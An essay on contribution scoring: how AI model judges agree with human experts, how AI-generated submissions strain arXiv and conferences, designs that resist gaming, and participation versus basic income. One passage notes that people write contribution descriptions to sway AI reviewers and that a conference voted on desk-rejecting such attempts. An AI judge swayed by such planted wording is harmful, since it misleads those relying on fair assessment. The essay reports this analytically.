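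For dependencies, the app fills in every weight, and the project's maintainer corrects the ones that look wrong, perhaps four to seven entries in a list of 70. One contestant, Anas, reasoned in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would edit only a few values, and so used the pre-filled weights as the main predictor. In another contestant's model, the AI's ranking of the dependencies supplied 60% of the predictive power. The same AI-generated weights also set the market's opening prices.

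This makes the check partly circular. Suppose a juror working alone would agree with the AI on 60% of questions, but adopts its suggestion on half of the rest after seeing it. The measured agreement is then 80%, although the AI is no better than before. A model trained to predict these answers will also look accurate.

The maintainers revised the AI's suggestions. Judging by Anas's figures for the three projects whose human weights were public, they moved about 17% of each project's money on average. One maintainer raised a dependency's weight because of planned work that the AI had no information about. An earlier version that asked maintainers to compare dependencies without AI suggestions largely failed. To measure the AI's influence, the organizers could hide the suggestions from a random half of the jurors and compare the answers.

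Another contestant's entry, by Ash, shows how easily a score for matching jurors can stop measuring judgment. After the organizers published the jurors' weights for the three projects that determined the public ranking, Ash worked out where and why an earlier model had gone wrong and wrote the reasons into a new model's instructions. The error fell from 0.36 to 0.075. Ash acknowledged that only the hidden test data would show whether the method worked on other projects.

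Ash also found that models could misjudge software they had not examined closely. They rated chai, a testing tool, between 1 and 4 out of 10 for its importance to a project called hardhat. Ash counted the files that used chai and found 161, which showed that the models had rated it too low.

### How well do model judges agree with experts?

AI models judge answers well when they can compare them with a correct one. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI memory, a model marked 300 answers as right or wrong using a reference answer for each, and it matched the human verdict 92.67% of the time. Few contributions have a reference answer. Legal writing is a better comparison because experts have standards for it but still disagree about quality.

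*BenGER* (2026) tested whether four models could grade exercises in German law at least as well as each of five human reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7 passed by matching three of the five, while the other two models matched one at most. Five reviewers are too few to settle the question. Agreement between model and human grades also fell when an AI had written the answer, which is more worrying for a contribution score. The correlation between their grades for whether the result was correct dropped from 0.76 to 0.62. In a separate comparison with a single expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human answers but failed completely on AI-written ones.

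In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a model's verdicts on 50 appeal cases. Agreement on the predicted outcome was 0.452 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this substantial, but it is moderate by the usual convention. Correlations on other qualities ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict.

A panel of models helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they all make the same errors. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives reason for concern, based on a small study of human rights cases. Three model judges agreed with one another far more (0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09) on how comprehensive an analysis was, yet each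 model's correlation with the humans' average score was only between 0.16 and 0.33.

Those low correlations are partly due to the human annotators, who were so inconsistent that even a perfect judge could hardly exceed a correlation of about 0.5 with their average. But the study shows that agreement among models is poor evidence that they are right.

Researchers also look for preferences that have nothing to do with quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes tests for several, such as swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict flips, and checking whether a judge favors longer answers. A preference for one position, like that of Deep Funding's simulated jurors, is fairly easy to cancel by asking twice with the order reversed. Length is harder to correct for, since a longer answer may be more informative. A judge might also prefer writing that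 resembles its own, which would penalize people who did the work but described it in their own plain words. *BenGER*'s lower agreement on AI-written answers doesn't establish this, because the grades could have been either too harsh or too generous.

Agreement also depends on which humans the model is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have valued different things, and the experts predicted their ratings no better than the model did. For a contribution score, the two groups might be professional social workers and the people they help.

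People can also write descriptions of their contributions to influence an AI model instead of informing it, which is impossible with a plain count of hours. In December 2025, the steering committee of ACM MM, a multimedia research conference, voted on grounds for rejecting papers without review, including attempts to sway AI reviewers. Evidence that looks honest can be false too. A model shown Meritown's edited volunteering photographs would have to notice the editing before it could judge the clean-up.

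### When contributions become cheap to produce

AI helps people produce contributions as well as judge them. The effect is visible early in scientific papers, because researchers have long gained status and jobs partly by publishing, and because arXiv, an archive where they post papers before formal review, reports how many are posted each month.

| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
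| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and the archive's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month while it works out new practices.

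Gault (2026) reports that the archive had seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles. Optimism's flat awards had encouraged similar splitting among software projects, but AI makes it much less work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

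Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, up 4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to call the cap a failure, since the total might have been higher without it. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

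Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of published science depend on moderators' time instead of on how much science people are doing. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The objection is valid for a productive scientist with three good papers in a month. But somebody has to tell those papers from the thin ones, and arXiv adopted the cap because it did not have enough people to do that.

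STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a different problem because some of the new papers were good. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list shows 1,665. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

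STOC now allows each author at most five submissions, and publishes them all under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Having one committee member watch each video once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 members.

The video tests whether the authors understand the paper, which a conference needs to know before it invites them to give a talk. It is little help in judging how much the paper benefits anyone. If an AI system proves an important theorem for somebody who cannot follow the proof, other mathematicians can still use the theorem. That person would get full credit under a score that measures benefit to others, but almost none under one that measures personal effort. Before AI, people rarely had to choose between these two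 measures.

When submissions become easier to produce, a judge's small errors also lead to more wrong payments. If a model judge wrongly accepts 5% of worthless submissions, a person who submits 100 of them will get about five accepted and is more than 99% likely to get at least one accepted. If the number of worthless submissions grew a hundredfold, the error rate would have to fall to 0.05% to keep the number of wrong payments constant.

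### Which faults would better models remove?

Models have improved quickly, so evidence about model judges goes out of date. Some of the legal graders were small models, and newer models have since overtaken all the graders. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, argues that AI can make reviewing faster and better, and that papers of top-conference quality done almost entirely by AI are becoming more common. A model that can do a kind of work should often be able to assess it.

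Better models should also make fewer mistakes from inattention or ignorance, such as defaulting to round numbers or underrating a tool that 161 files use. They could read every contribution instead of a sample, more cheaply than any human panel could. They could also read the plans and discussions that explain why a dependency will matter next year. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, so the judge only has to decide whether the theorem is important.

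A better model would leave other faults in place. In Deep Funding, it would predict the jurors more closely, including any bias they share. If two jurors rank projects differently because one values security and the other values new users, a more intelligent model wouldn't make either of them wrong. Narayanan found that a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap with the crowdworkers. Somebody has to decide whose judgment the model should follow, just as Optimism's analysts had to decide whether growth counted for more than retention.

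A better judge also may not have an advantage over the people it judges, because they can use equally good models to produce and present their work. Whether judging improves faster than gaming is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields. Software is a favorable case, because a judge can run the code. An account of an afternoon spent with a lonely neighbor is much harder to check, and a model can now write a convincing one for someone who stayed at home. If someone did visit the neighbor but wrote nothing down, the judge has no account to assess.

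## Which designs reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Replacing a count with a model judge leaves the rest of a scoring system unchanged. Raters still use the same scale, anyone can still open a second account, and the reward still depends on the score. Designers have tried changing each of these, but most of the changes also burden people who were never gaming the score.

### Scales with room above "good"

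One remedy for inflated ratings is to change the answers that raters choose from. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested this on the freelance platform that Filippas and colleagues had studied. For 90 days the platform added an optional question to the form that clients complete after a job, and randomly assigned clients to different versions of it. One group rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Another answered the same question with "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" or "Best possible freelancer!". Other groups compared the freelancer with their expectations or with people they had hired before.

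Clients gave the highest possible rating 80.6% of the time on the numeric scale, but never more than 35.8% of the time on any of the worded scales. Garg and Johari suggest that clients don't feel dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, because that is what five stars has come to mean, but would feel dishonest calling the same person the best freelancer they had ever hired.

One result doesn't fit the idea that clients inflate ratings out of kindness. Clients comparing the freelancer with others they had hired gave an average of 3.78 on a scale from 0 to 5 when they read that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, and 3.76 when they did not. Perhaps they didn't notice the sentence or didn't believe it, or the wording of the scale had already made honesty easier, since "above average" sounds like praise.

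The worded ratings did not visibly inflate during the trial, whereas ratings on a numeric scale the platform introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the first three months. But the trial lasted only 90 days, and frequent raters did become more generous, by perhaps a full point over 100 ratings. If the platform began removing freelancers rated only "good", clients would probably stop choosing that word.

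Worded scales also take more reading. When the platform showed the answers in random order, 25.2% of ratings went to whichever answer came first, compared with the 16.7% expected if every client read carefully. That gap would appear if one client in ten clicked the first answer without reading. Ratings can also be more spread out without being accurate, since more than 80% of freelancers were rated "above average" or better.

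A six-step scale may also be less fair, because it lets customers express small prejudices in their ratings. The home-services platform that switched to thumbs up or down closed its racial gap by removing that option.

### Formulas that expect people to respond

Rule-makers can also account for gaming when they design a formula, a problem that computer scientists study as strategic classification. The rule-maker chooses the formula first, knowing that people will respond to it. People can then change the features that the formula uses, but doing so takes effort or money.

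In a simple version, the formula rewards each unit of some activity with b, and moving x units away from one's natural behavior reduces the person's gain by cx²/2. The person gains most at x = b/c, so doubling the reward doubles the distortion, and an activity that is ten times as hard to fake (ten times the c) moves a tenth as far. A rule-maker who knows c for each activity can predict how people will respond to any set of weights, and pick the weights that will be most accurate after everyone has adjusted.

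Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried this on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded phone use, much like the apps Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan. In the first stage, participants earned money for changing one habit at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. Their responses gave an estimate of c for each habit. Texts were easy to manipulate, calls were harder, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones.

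In the second stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, say, high earners. The standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners had sent fewer. The robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents. With the estimated c of 0.035, a person of ordinary gaming skill would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard formula and three fewer under the robust one.

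Some participants knew only the goal, while others saw the whole formula in plain language, with sliders that calculated their pay. The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, across all the goals.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

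Revealing the standard formula made its errors 23% larger than when it was secret. The robust formula, when revealed, had errors only 9.3% larger than those of the secret standard formula. For the income goal alone, the difference between the two revealed formulas could easily have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that anticipating gaming helps, but the underlying scores were poor. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so neither formula was much use for finding high earners. The method also needs months of paid experiments to estimate the costs of manipulation. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) instead asked people how they would respond to payments. The cost of manipulating outgoing texts, estimated from their answers, was about a hundred times too high. A formula built on these answers was still expected to achieve about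 four fifths of the improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

A contribution score is harder to protect from gaming because the behavior it measures can itself cause the outcome. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), says that its model leaves out such behavior. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so every change in the experiment could count as manipulation. But a volunteer who responds to a score by visiting more people has helped more. The robust formula would still give visits less weight because people change them in response to the score. To avoid that, the town would have to tell real extra visits from invented ones, but it adopted a formula because it couldn't observe the visits.

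### Trust that starts from known members

All these formulas assume that each account belongs to a different person, which may not hold where accounts are free. A reputation function scores everyone in a network based on who vouches for whom. It is symmetric, by Traupman's definition, if relabeling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of links matters. It is sybilproof if nobody can gain by creating false accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts.

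An attacker can copy the entire network, inventing a false account for every real one and a false link for every real link. The most respected member then has a double in an identical position. A symmetric function has to give both the same score, so the attacker owns an account that ties for first place.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions are sybilproof. An asymmetric function treats certain named members differently, for instance by letting all trust start from them. Textbook PageRank gave every package a starting score of 0.15, so a ring of empty packages could earn so much. If only trusted packages have a starting score, a ring that no trusted package depends on gets nothing.

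Now suppose a trusted package with a score of 1 has ten dependencies, one of them in the ring. It passes 0.85/10, or 0.085, into the ring. The score then circulates among the ring's packages, losing 15% at each step, until their total settles at 0.085/0.15, or 0.57. The total is the same for ten fake packages as for ten thousand. The ring still gets more than a single package would, so this version is not fully sybilproof. But to raise the total, the attacker has to win over additional trusted members instead of creating more accounts. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, propose stricter conditions for networks whose members do work for one another.

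Defenses for social networks spread trust from honest members in much the same way. They assume that honest people are well connected to each other and have few links to fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat these defenses. Honest people at the edge also receive little trust. A newcomer has no links yet, and a woman who helps only her next-door neighbor may never get any. Whoever picks the first trusted members also has a great deal of power. If a town starts with the heads of its five largest charities, its score will partly measure how close residents are to those five people.

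### One account per person

Another way to stop false accounts is to check who people are. Douceur showed that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A government can act as that authority. A less official method is the "pseudonym party", where people attend simultaneous gatherings in person and each receives one token, since nobody can be at two gatherings at once.

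Identity checks reduce the need to distrust newcomers, because a person with a bad record can't start again with a new identity. They also exclude some of the people whom contribution scores, or the help that depends on them, are often supposed to reach. Someone who looks after a parent with dementia may be unable to leave the house for a pseudonym party, and someone who sleeps in a shelter may have lost the documents that a government office requires.

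Suppose a program has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake, and a check that catches every fake but wrongly rejects 2% of real people. The check blocks 10,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real people, or almost two real people for each fake. That might still be justified if the fake accounts would otherwise drain the fund.

The other drawback is a loss of privacy. If every contribution is attached to one verified identity, the register shows who volunteers at an HIV clinic, who attends which church and who is at home on Tuesday afternoons. Friedman and Resnick described a cryptographic way to give each person a single free pseudonym that they cannot replace, so that a system could recognize repeat users without knowing their names. In a small town, though, a neighbor could probably still recognize someone from a year of dated contributions.

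### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, looks for approval that is hard for any one group to supply. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm explains every rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

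It estimates all of these from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. When one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the difference. A note's helpfulness score counts only the approval that leanings and generosity don't explain. A note generally needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a leaning between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear in public.

In this simplified example, the two camps have leanings of +1 and −1, and the first two terms add up to 0.2 for everyone.

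| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 people in one camp | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from 10 people in the other | 0 | 0.7 |
| Simple average | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Note's leaning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A plain average would favor note A. The algorithm publishes only note B, since note A's popularity came from one side.

The real algorithm also lowers the helpfulness of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that each note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B would therefore need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and a slightly weaker note at 0.45 would need 72. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few friends liked it, but many notes never get that many ratings.

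Between November 2025 and August 2026, people and AI systems wrote 857,256 notes, and X published 91,670 of them, or 11%. Many of the rest should not have been published. But Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other main condition and found that a third would pass with more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier data in which published notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people who would see the post had already seen it.

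Low publication rates may also drive writers away. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found high turnover among note writers and a falling share of helpful notes. The 11% suggests the fall has at least paused, though the studies cover different periods and X has since changed its algorithm.

Requiring agreement gives each camp something close to a veto. Truong and colleagues ran the core algorithm on simulated ratings and found that it published none of the good notes once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down. Raters who disagree with the consensus normally lose their influence, but this many of them shifted the consensus. Real raters may be less determined, and X has safeguards outside the core algorithm.

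People can also fake agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) used X's historical data to show that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. They would do this by voting so that the algorithm places them in opposing camps. A "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's helpfulness, presumably because the algorithm attributes the rating to politics. X has since introduced countermeasures.

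Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is stronger on eight measures than the evidence for at least five notes X has already published. Adding this rule to the current system would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. Among randomly chosen raters, 86% of ratings for the extra notes were favorable, compared with 91% for the notes X published under its own system. The rule would also make notes harder to suppress but easier to promote dishonestly. A single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts working together could promote 17.7%, up from 4.0%.

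For most contributions, blocking would probably be the bigger problem. Thousands of people with different politics can read the same note, but only two people saw the visit to a lonely neighbor. The method also favors uncontroversial work, so volunteers who plant flowers would do better than those who hand out clean needles, regardless of which group helps more. Agreement may also be meaningless where one side is afraid to vote. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned of risks in expanding a similar system on Facebook and Instagram to countries with repressive governments.

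### Keeping the formula secret

X publishes its algorithm, so outsiders could find these weaknesses. Many lenders and platforms keep theirs secret. In Kenya, secrecy worked for a while because people guessed badly. Participants who knew only the goal changed their behavior in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Those asked to act like high earners seem to have sent more texts, although real high earners sent fewer.

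Keeping a formula secret may not stop a patient professional from learning it. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, worked out the formula, and took $30,000 in one day. A public benefit would face the same risk, since its applicants can compare results.

Secrecy also makes a score very hard to appeal. A woman whose score falls from 80 to 60 can't tell whether the town lost her records, stopped counting what she does, or mistook her for somebody else. The Kenyan experiment gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by telling her. Replacing a secret standard formula with a public robust one raised errors by 9.3%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 18%. That loss seems acceptable when the score decides who gets an apartment. It could be larger in practice, because the participants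 had only a week and stood to gain only a few dollars.

### Random audits

A town can publish its whole formula and keep secret only which records it will check. If someone invents hours worth $100 and the town audits 2% of records, the fraud is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than $4,900 on top of losing the $100. If the town audits 20%, a penalty of $400 is enough. The town must choose between expensive auditing and harsh punishment, and harsh punishment hurts honest people when auditors make mistakes. If 100,000 honest people submit records, the town audits 2% of them, and auditors wrongly accuse one in a hundred of those they check, 20 honest people would be fined $4,900 each.

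Random selection also lets the town estimate what share of its records are false. If auditors check 400 records at random and find that 40 are false, the town can infer that roughly 7% to 13% of all its records are false. Few of the systems in the earlier sections ever had such an estimate.

Auditors still need a way to find out what happened. They can run a program's code or ask a neighbor whether anyone visited, but asking is intrusive, and the neighbor may be confused or loyal to the volunteer. It also matters who the auditors work for. Meritown's inspectors, for example, answered to officials who wanted high totals.

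### Changing the rules: research funding in Lithuania

Rule-makers who discover gaming often respond by changing the formula. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeatedly refitting a formula to people's latest behavior worked nearly as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, refitting eventually did worse than never updating the formula.

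Lithuania's universities went through a longer cycle of this kind between 2005 and 2022. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* summarizes a study based on policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews. To help Lithuanian research reach the wider world, the government tied research funding to articles in journals listed by international databases such as Web of Science. From 2009, the databases added some Lithuanian universities' own journals, so academics could publish at home and have their articles count as international.

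Policymakers answered with stricter numerical thresholds and eventually a list of suspended journals whose articles earned nothing. Universities then offered staff bonuses for articles in highly ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to new outlets. The government may have wanted some of this last shift, since an article that has to persuade foreign editors could well be better than one in the author's own university journal. The summary gives no independent measure of research quality, so we can't tell from it how much the research improved.

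It does offer an explanation for why the cycle continued. Lithuania has a small research community, and the same senior scholars did research, ran institutions, judged others' work and helped write the criteria. They learned of each new rule early and could shape it to suit themselves. Optimism's voters were in a similar position.

Giving the job to outsiders would reduce the conflict of interest, but outsiders know less about the work. Each change also burdens people who weren't gaming anything. A researcher may spend three years on an article for a journal that no longer counts by the time the article appears. Someone appealing a score has to find out which version of the rules applied at the time. Keeping the rules unchanged for several years and announcing changes in advance would spare them this, but would leave known loopholes open for longer.

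### Making the score matter less

Lowering the stakes weakens every kind of gaming, and designers can do it without knowing how people cheat. It also makes the score a more accurate measure of true contribution, as in the earlier numerical example, and reduces the harm that mistakes do to the people affected.

Paying in proportion to activity lowers the stakes of each hour without changing the maximum reward. Suppose a benefit worth $600 a month requires 80 hours of activity. Under an all-or-nothing rule, someone with 79 hours has a strong reason to invent one more, because it is worth $600. If the program instead pays $7.50 for each hour up to 80, the invented hour is worth only $7.50, and an honest person who loses the record of an hour loses only that amount. A similar sliding scale would have removed the cliff in Colombia's poverty scores. It does little about wholesale fraud, because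 a person who invents all 80 hours still gets $600.

Reducing the total reward does address that kind of fraud, but people also stop giving some real help, as happened when South Korea stopped giving students credit for outside volunteering. If the stakes are very low, a score can end up serving no purpose, as in Xiamen.

A grant program that relies less on a score needs another way to divide its fixed budget. A committee may favor people it knows, and a lottery ignores how much anyone has done. The program could also pay every applicant equally. Optimism's program for programming tools had up to 8 million OP and 151 applicants, so equal shares would have been at most about 53,000 OP each. Projects would have had no reason to inflate their numbers, but any of them could have nearly doubled its money by applying twice.

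## Should income depend on an AI's measure of contribution when paid work is scarce?

Equal shares are also one answer to the larger question of how to distribute income in a post-labor economy. Such an economy would still produce plenty, but the output would belong to whoever owned the machines. Governments could pay everyone the same amount, pay people for what they contribute, or combine the two.

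US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and attributed 38,579 of them, or 40%, to AI, according to *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) from BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and one month of announcements doesn't show that paid work is ending. BIEN claims only that AI is changing the labor market faster than existing welfare states can handle.

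### Paying people to contribute

In the 1990s, the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income. The state would pay it, without a means test, to everyone who took part in society in some recognized way. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) quotes his list of who would qualify. People would qualify through a job, approved study or volunteering, or caring for someone young, old or disabled, as would those who were too sick or disabled to work, or unemployed but available for work. Atkinson called this "a wider definition of social contribution".

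The participation condition was partly a political concession. Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, expected an unconditional income to struggle to win support because voters worried about dependency. He wanted the payment to supplement social insurance and reduce the number of people on means-tested benefits. Atkinson (2015) later presented participation income as one of two options, the other being to restore social insurance.

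Atkinson's test is pass or fail, so it is not a full contribution score. Someone who cares for two parents gets no more than someone who cares for one, and nobody gains by exaggerating once they have qualified.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology investor, proposed a "social investment stipend" in the book *AI Superpowers* (2018). SF Magazine's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes Lee calling it a "decent government salary" for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. Lee objects that basic income neglects people's need for purpose, according to a reader's review on NetGalley. But in Noema's *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee's first priority is ensuring that nobody goes without food, shelter or basic health care. Taken together, these proposals would still meet the basic needs of people who do none of the work the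 stipend rewards.

Other supporters emphasize reciprocity. The Social Policy Association's *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* argues that a basic income could undermine the legitimacy of public support because it gives recipients no chance to give anything back. In *A defence of participation income*, Pérez-Muñoz (2016) sees a participation income as a kind of civic service program for needs that businesses don't meet. In *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, Pérez-Muñoz expects it to meet those needs more reliably than a basic income, though a basic income might also free people to meet them.

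Another motive for a participation income is to recognize unpaid care. Hiilamo and Komp (2018) found elements of such an income in the labor market policies of Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands.

Two newer schemes are narrower. AI Dividend, a pilot that technology and labor groups launched in May 2026, combines $1,000 a month with training, mentoring and project work. It is working with about 270 laid-off Oracle workers, according to *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026). The pilot is closer to retraining than to a wage for care. *Universal Prompt Income*, an undated proposal, would add to a basic income by paying people for tasks such as reviewing AI training data, though AI may soon do those tasks too.

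### Paying people without conditions

A basic income goes to everyone, whatever they do. Fortune (2026) reports that Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, suggested "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) together with lifelong learning for workers in industries that AI eliminates. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" but has given few details.

Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, group basic income with a job guarantee, under which the state offers a job to anyone willing and able to work. They call both unconditional because neither depends on a person's work history or savings, and argue that neither requires welfare officials to monitor people's lives. This is clearly true of basic income. A job guarantee requires someone to decide which jobs are useful and check that people turn up, but an ordinary supervisor can do this without investigating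 anyone's home life.

Others would give people a share of the capital. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has become less enthusiastic about basic income and now favors collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something similar. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks replies that private schemes could make citizens dependent on companies, and that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes that a legislature pass a tax on corporate equity now. The tax would be collected only once an index of job disruption reached a set level, so politicians could support the plan even if they disagreed about how much disruption to expect.

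A dividend large enough to live on needs a very large fund. In a country with 100 million adults, paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $1.2 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would have to hold $30 trillion to cover that. A government could start with a small dividend and raise it as the fund grew, but people who lost their jobs early would need tax-funded support in the meantime.

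The political objection to all these plans is that people get "something for nothing", a phrase the political theorist Goodin uses in defending basic income. That objection is strongest when most people work and a few don't. It would be weaker in an economy where most voters received the payment, though people who still worked, such as nurses and engineers, might object more strongly. Supporters of a dividend can also answer that private shareholders don't have to volunteer to collect theirs.

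### Accept almost anything, or police it

De Wispelaere and Stirton asked how an official would actually apply a participation requirement, and drafted three versions.

The first requires ten hours a week of employment, volunteering for a charity, university study, or care for a dependent parent, child or spouse. This rule is easy to understand, but it leaves out a man who looks after his neighbor. People may also set up dubious charities or enroll in undemanding courses to qualify. De Wispelaere and Stirton call this "creative compliance", obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

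Another version pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". This wording captures the purpose and leaves fewer technicalities to exploit, but each caseworker has to decide what society values. The last version lists every approved job, course, volunteer role and type of care. Such a list could be accurate, but it would be so long that claimants wouldn't know their rights and overworked caseworkers would take shortcuts.

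Even a perfect rule for what counts as a contribution needs evidence of who meets it. Payrolls show who has a job and university records show who is enrolled, but no comparable record shows who cares for a relative at home, so the state has to inspect people's lives or take their word for it.

De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a participation income can have only two of three things: a broad definition of participation, an enforced requirement to participate, and manageable administration. If officials accept almost any claim, the program effectively becomes a basic income. If they count only what is easy to check, it becomes workfare, which ties benefits to paid work or training for it. If they strictly enforce a broad requirement, it becomes expensive and intrusive. Supporters would disagree about which to choose, so the compromise that made the idea popular would collapse once someone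 tried to implement it.

The Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that favors basic income, cites a calculation by Malcolm Torry that Atkinson's criteria would exclude only 1.2% of the UK's population, at considerable administrative cost. Among 50 million adults, that would be 600,000 people. If the checks also wrongly rejected 1.2% of the remaining adults, they would exclude almost 593,000 people who qualified.

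Torry's figure also reflects an economy with plenty of jobs. Nebraska's Medicaid checks relied almost entirely on payroll records, which would settle far fewer cases in a post-labor economy. Atkinson's list includes unemployed people who are available for work, a condition anyone could meet even if there were no jobs. Keeping that category would exclude hardly anyone, but without it a government would have to verify the care, study and volunteering of most of the population.

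Some supporters reply that citizens should help write the requirements. This could make the rules more legitimate, and perhaps less humiliating, but officials would still have to check who had met them. Pérez-Muñoz's civic service model would make this checking easier if public bodies organized the service and recorded attendance. It would help least with a daughter caring for her father at home, one of the people Atkinson most clearly meant to include.

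The philosopher Brian Barry welcomed the instability because he guessed that the cost and intrusiveness of the checks might lead a country to replace participation income with basic income. De Wispelaere and Stirton answer that the same complaints could lead politicians to tighten the rules instead. The new Medicaid requirements are some evidence for their view.

### A trained system that won votes

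AI might change this argument by finding better rules or by doing the checking. Experiments have mostly tested the first possibility.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 in some groups and less in others. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

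The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records from pilot games. They then trained another network by trial and error to design a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

The table shows the three main alternatives. In the example, the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player gives both of their coins, so the fund grows to 17.6 coins.

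| Rival rule | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

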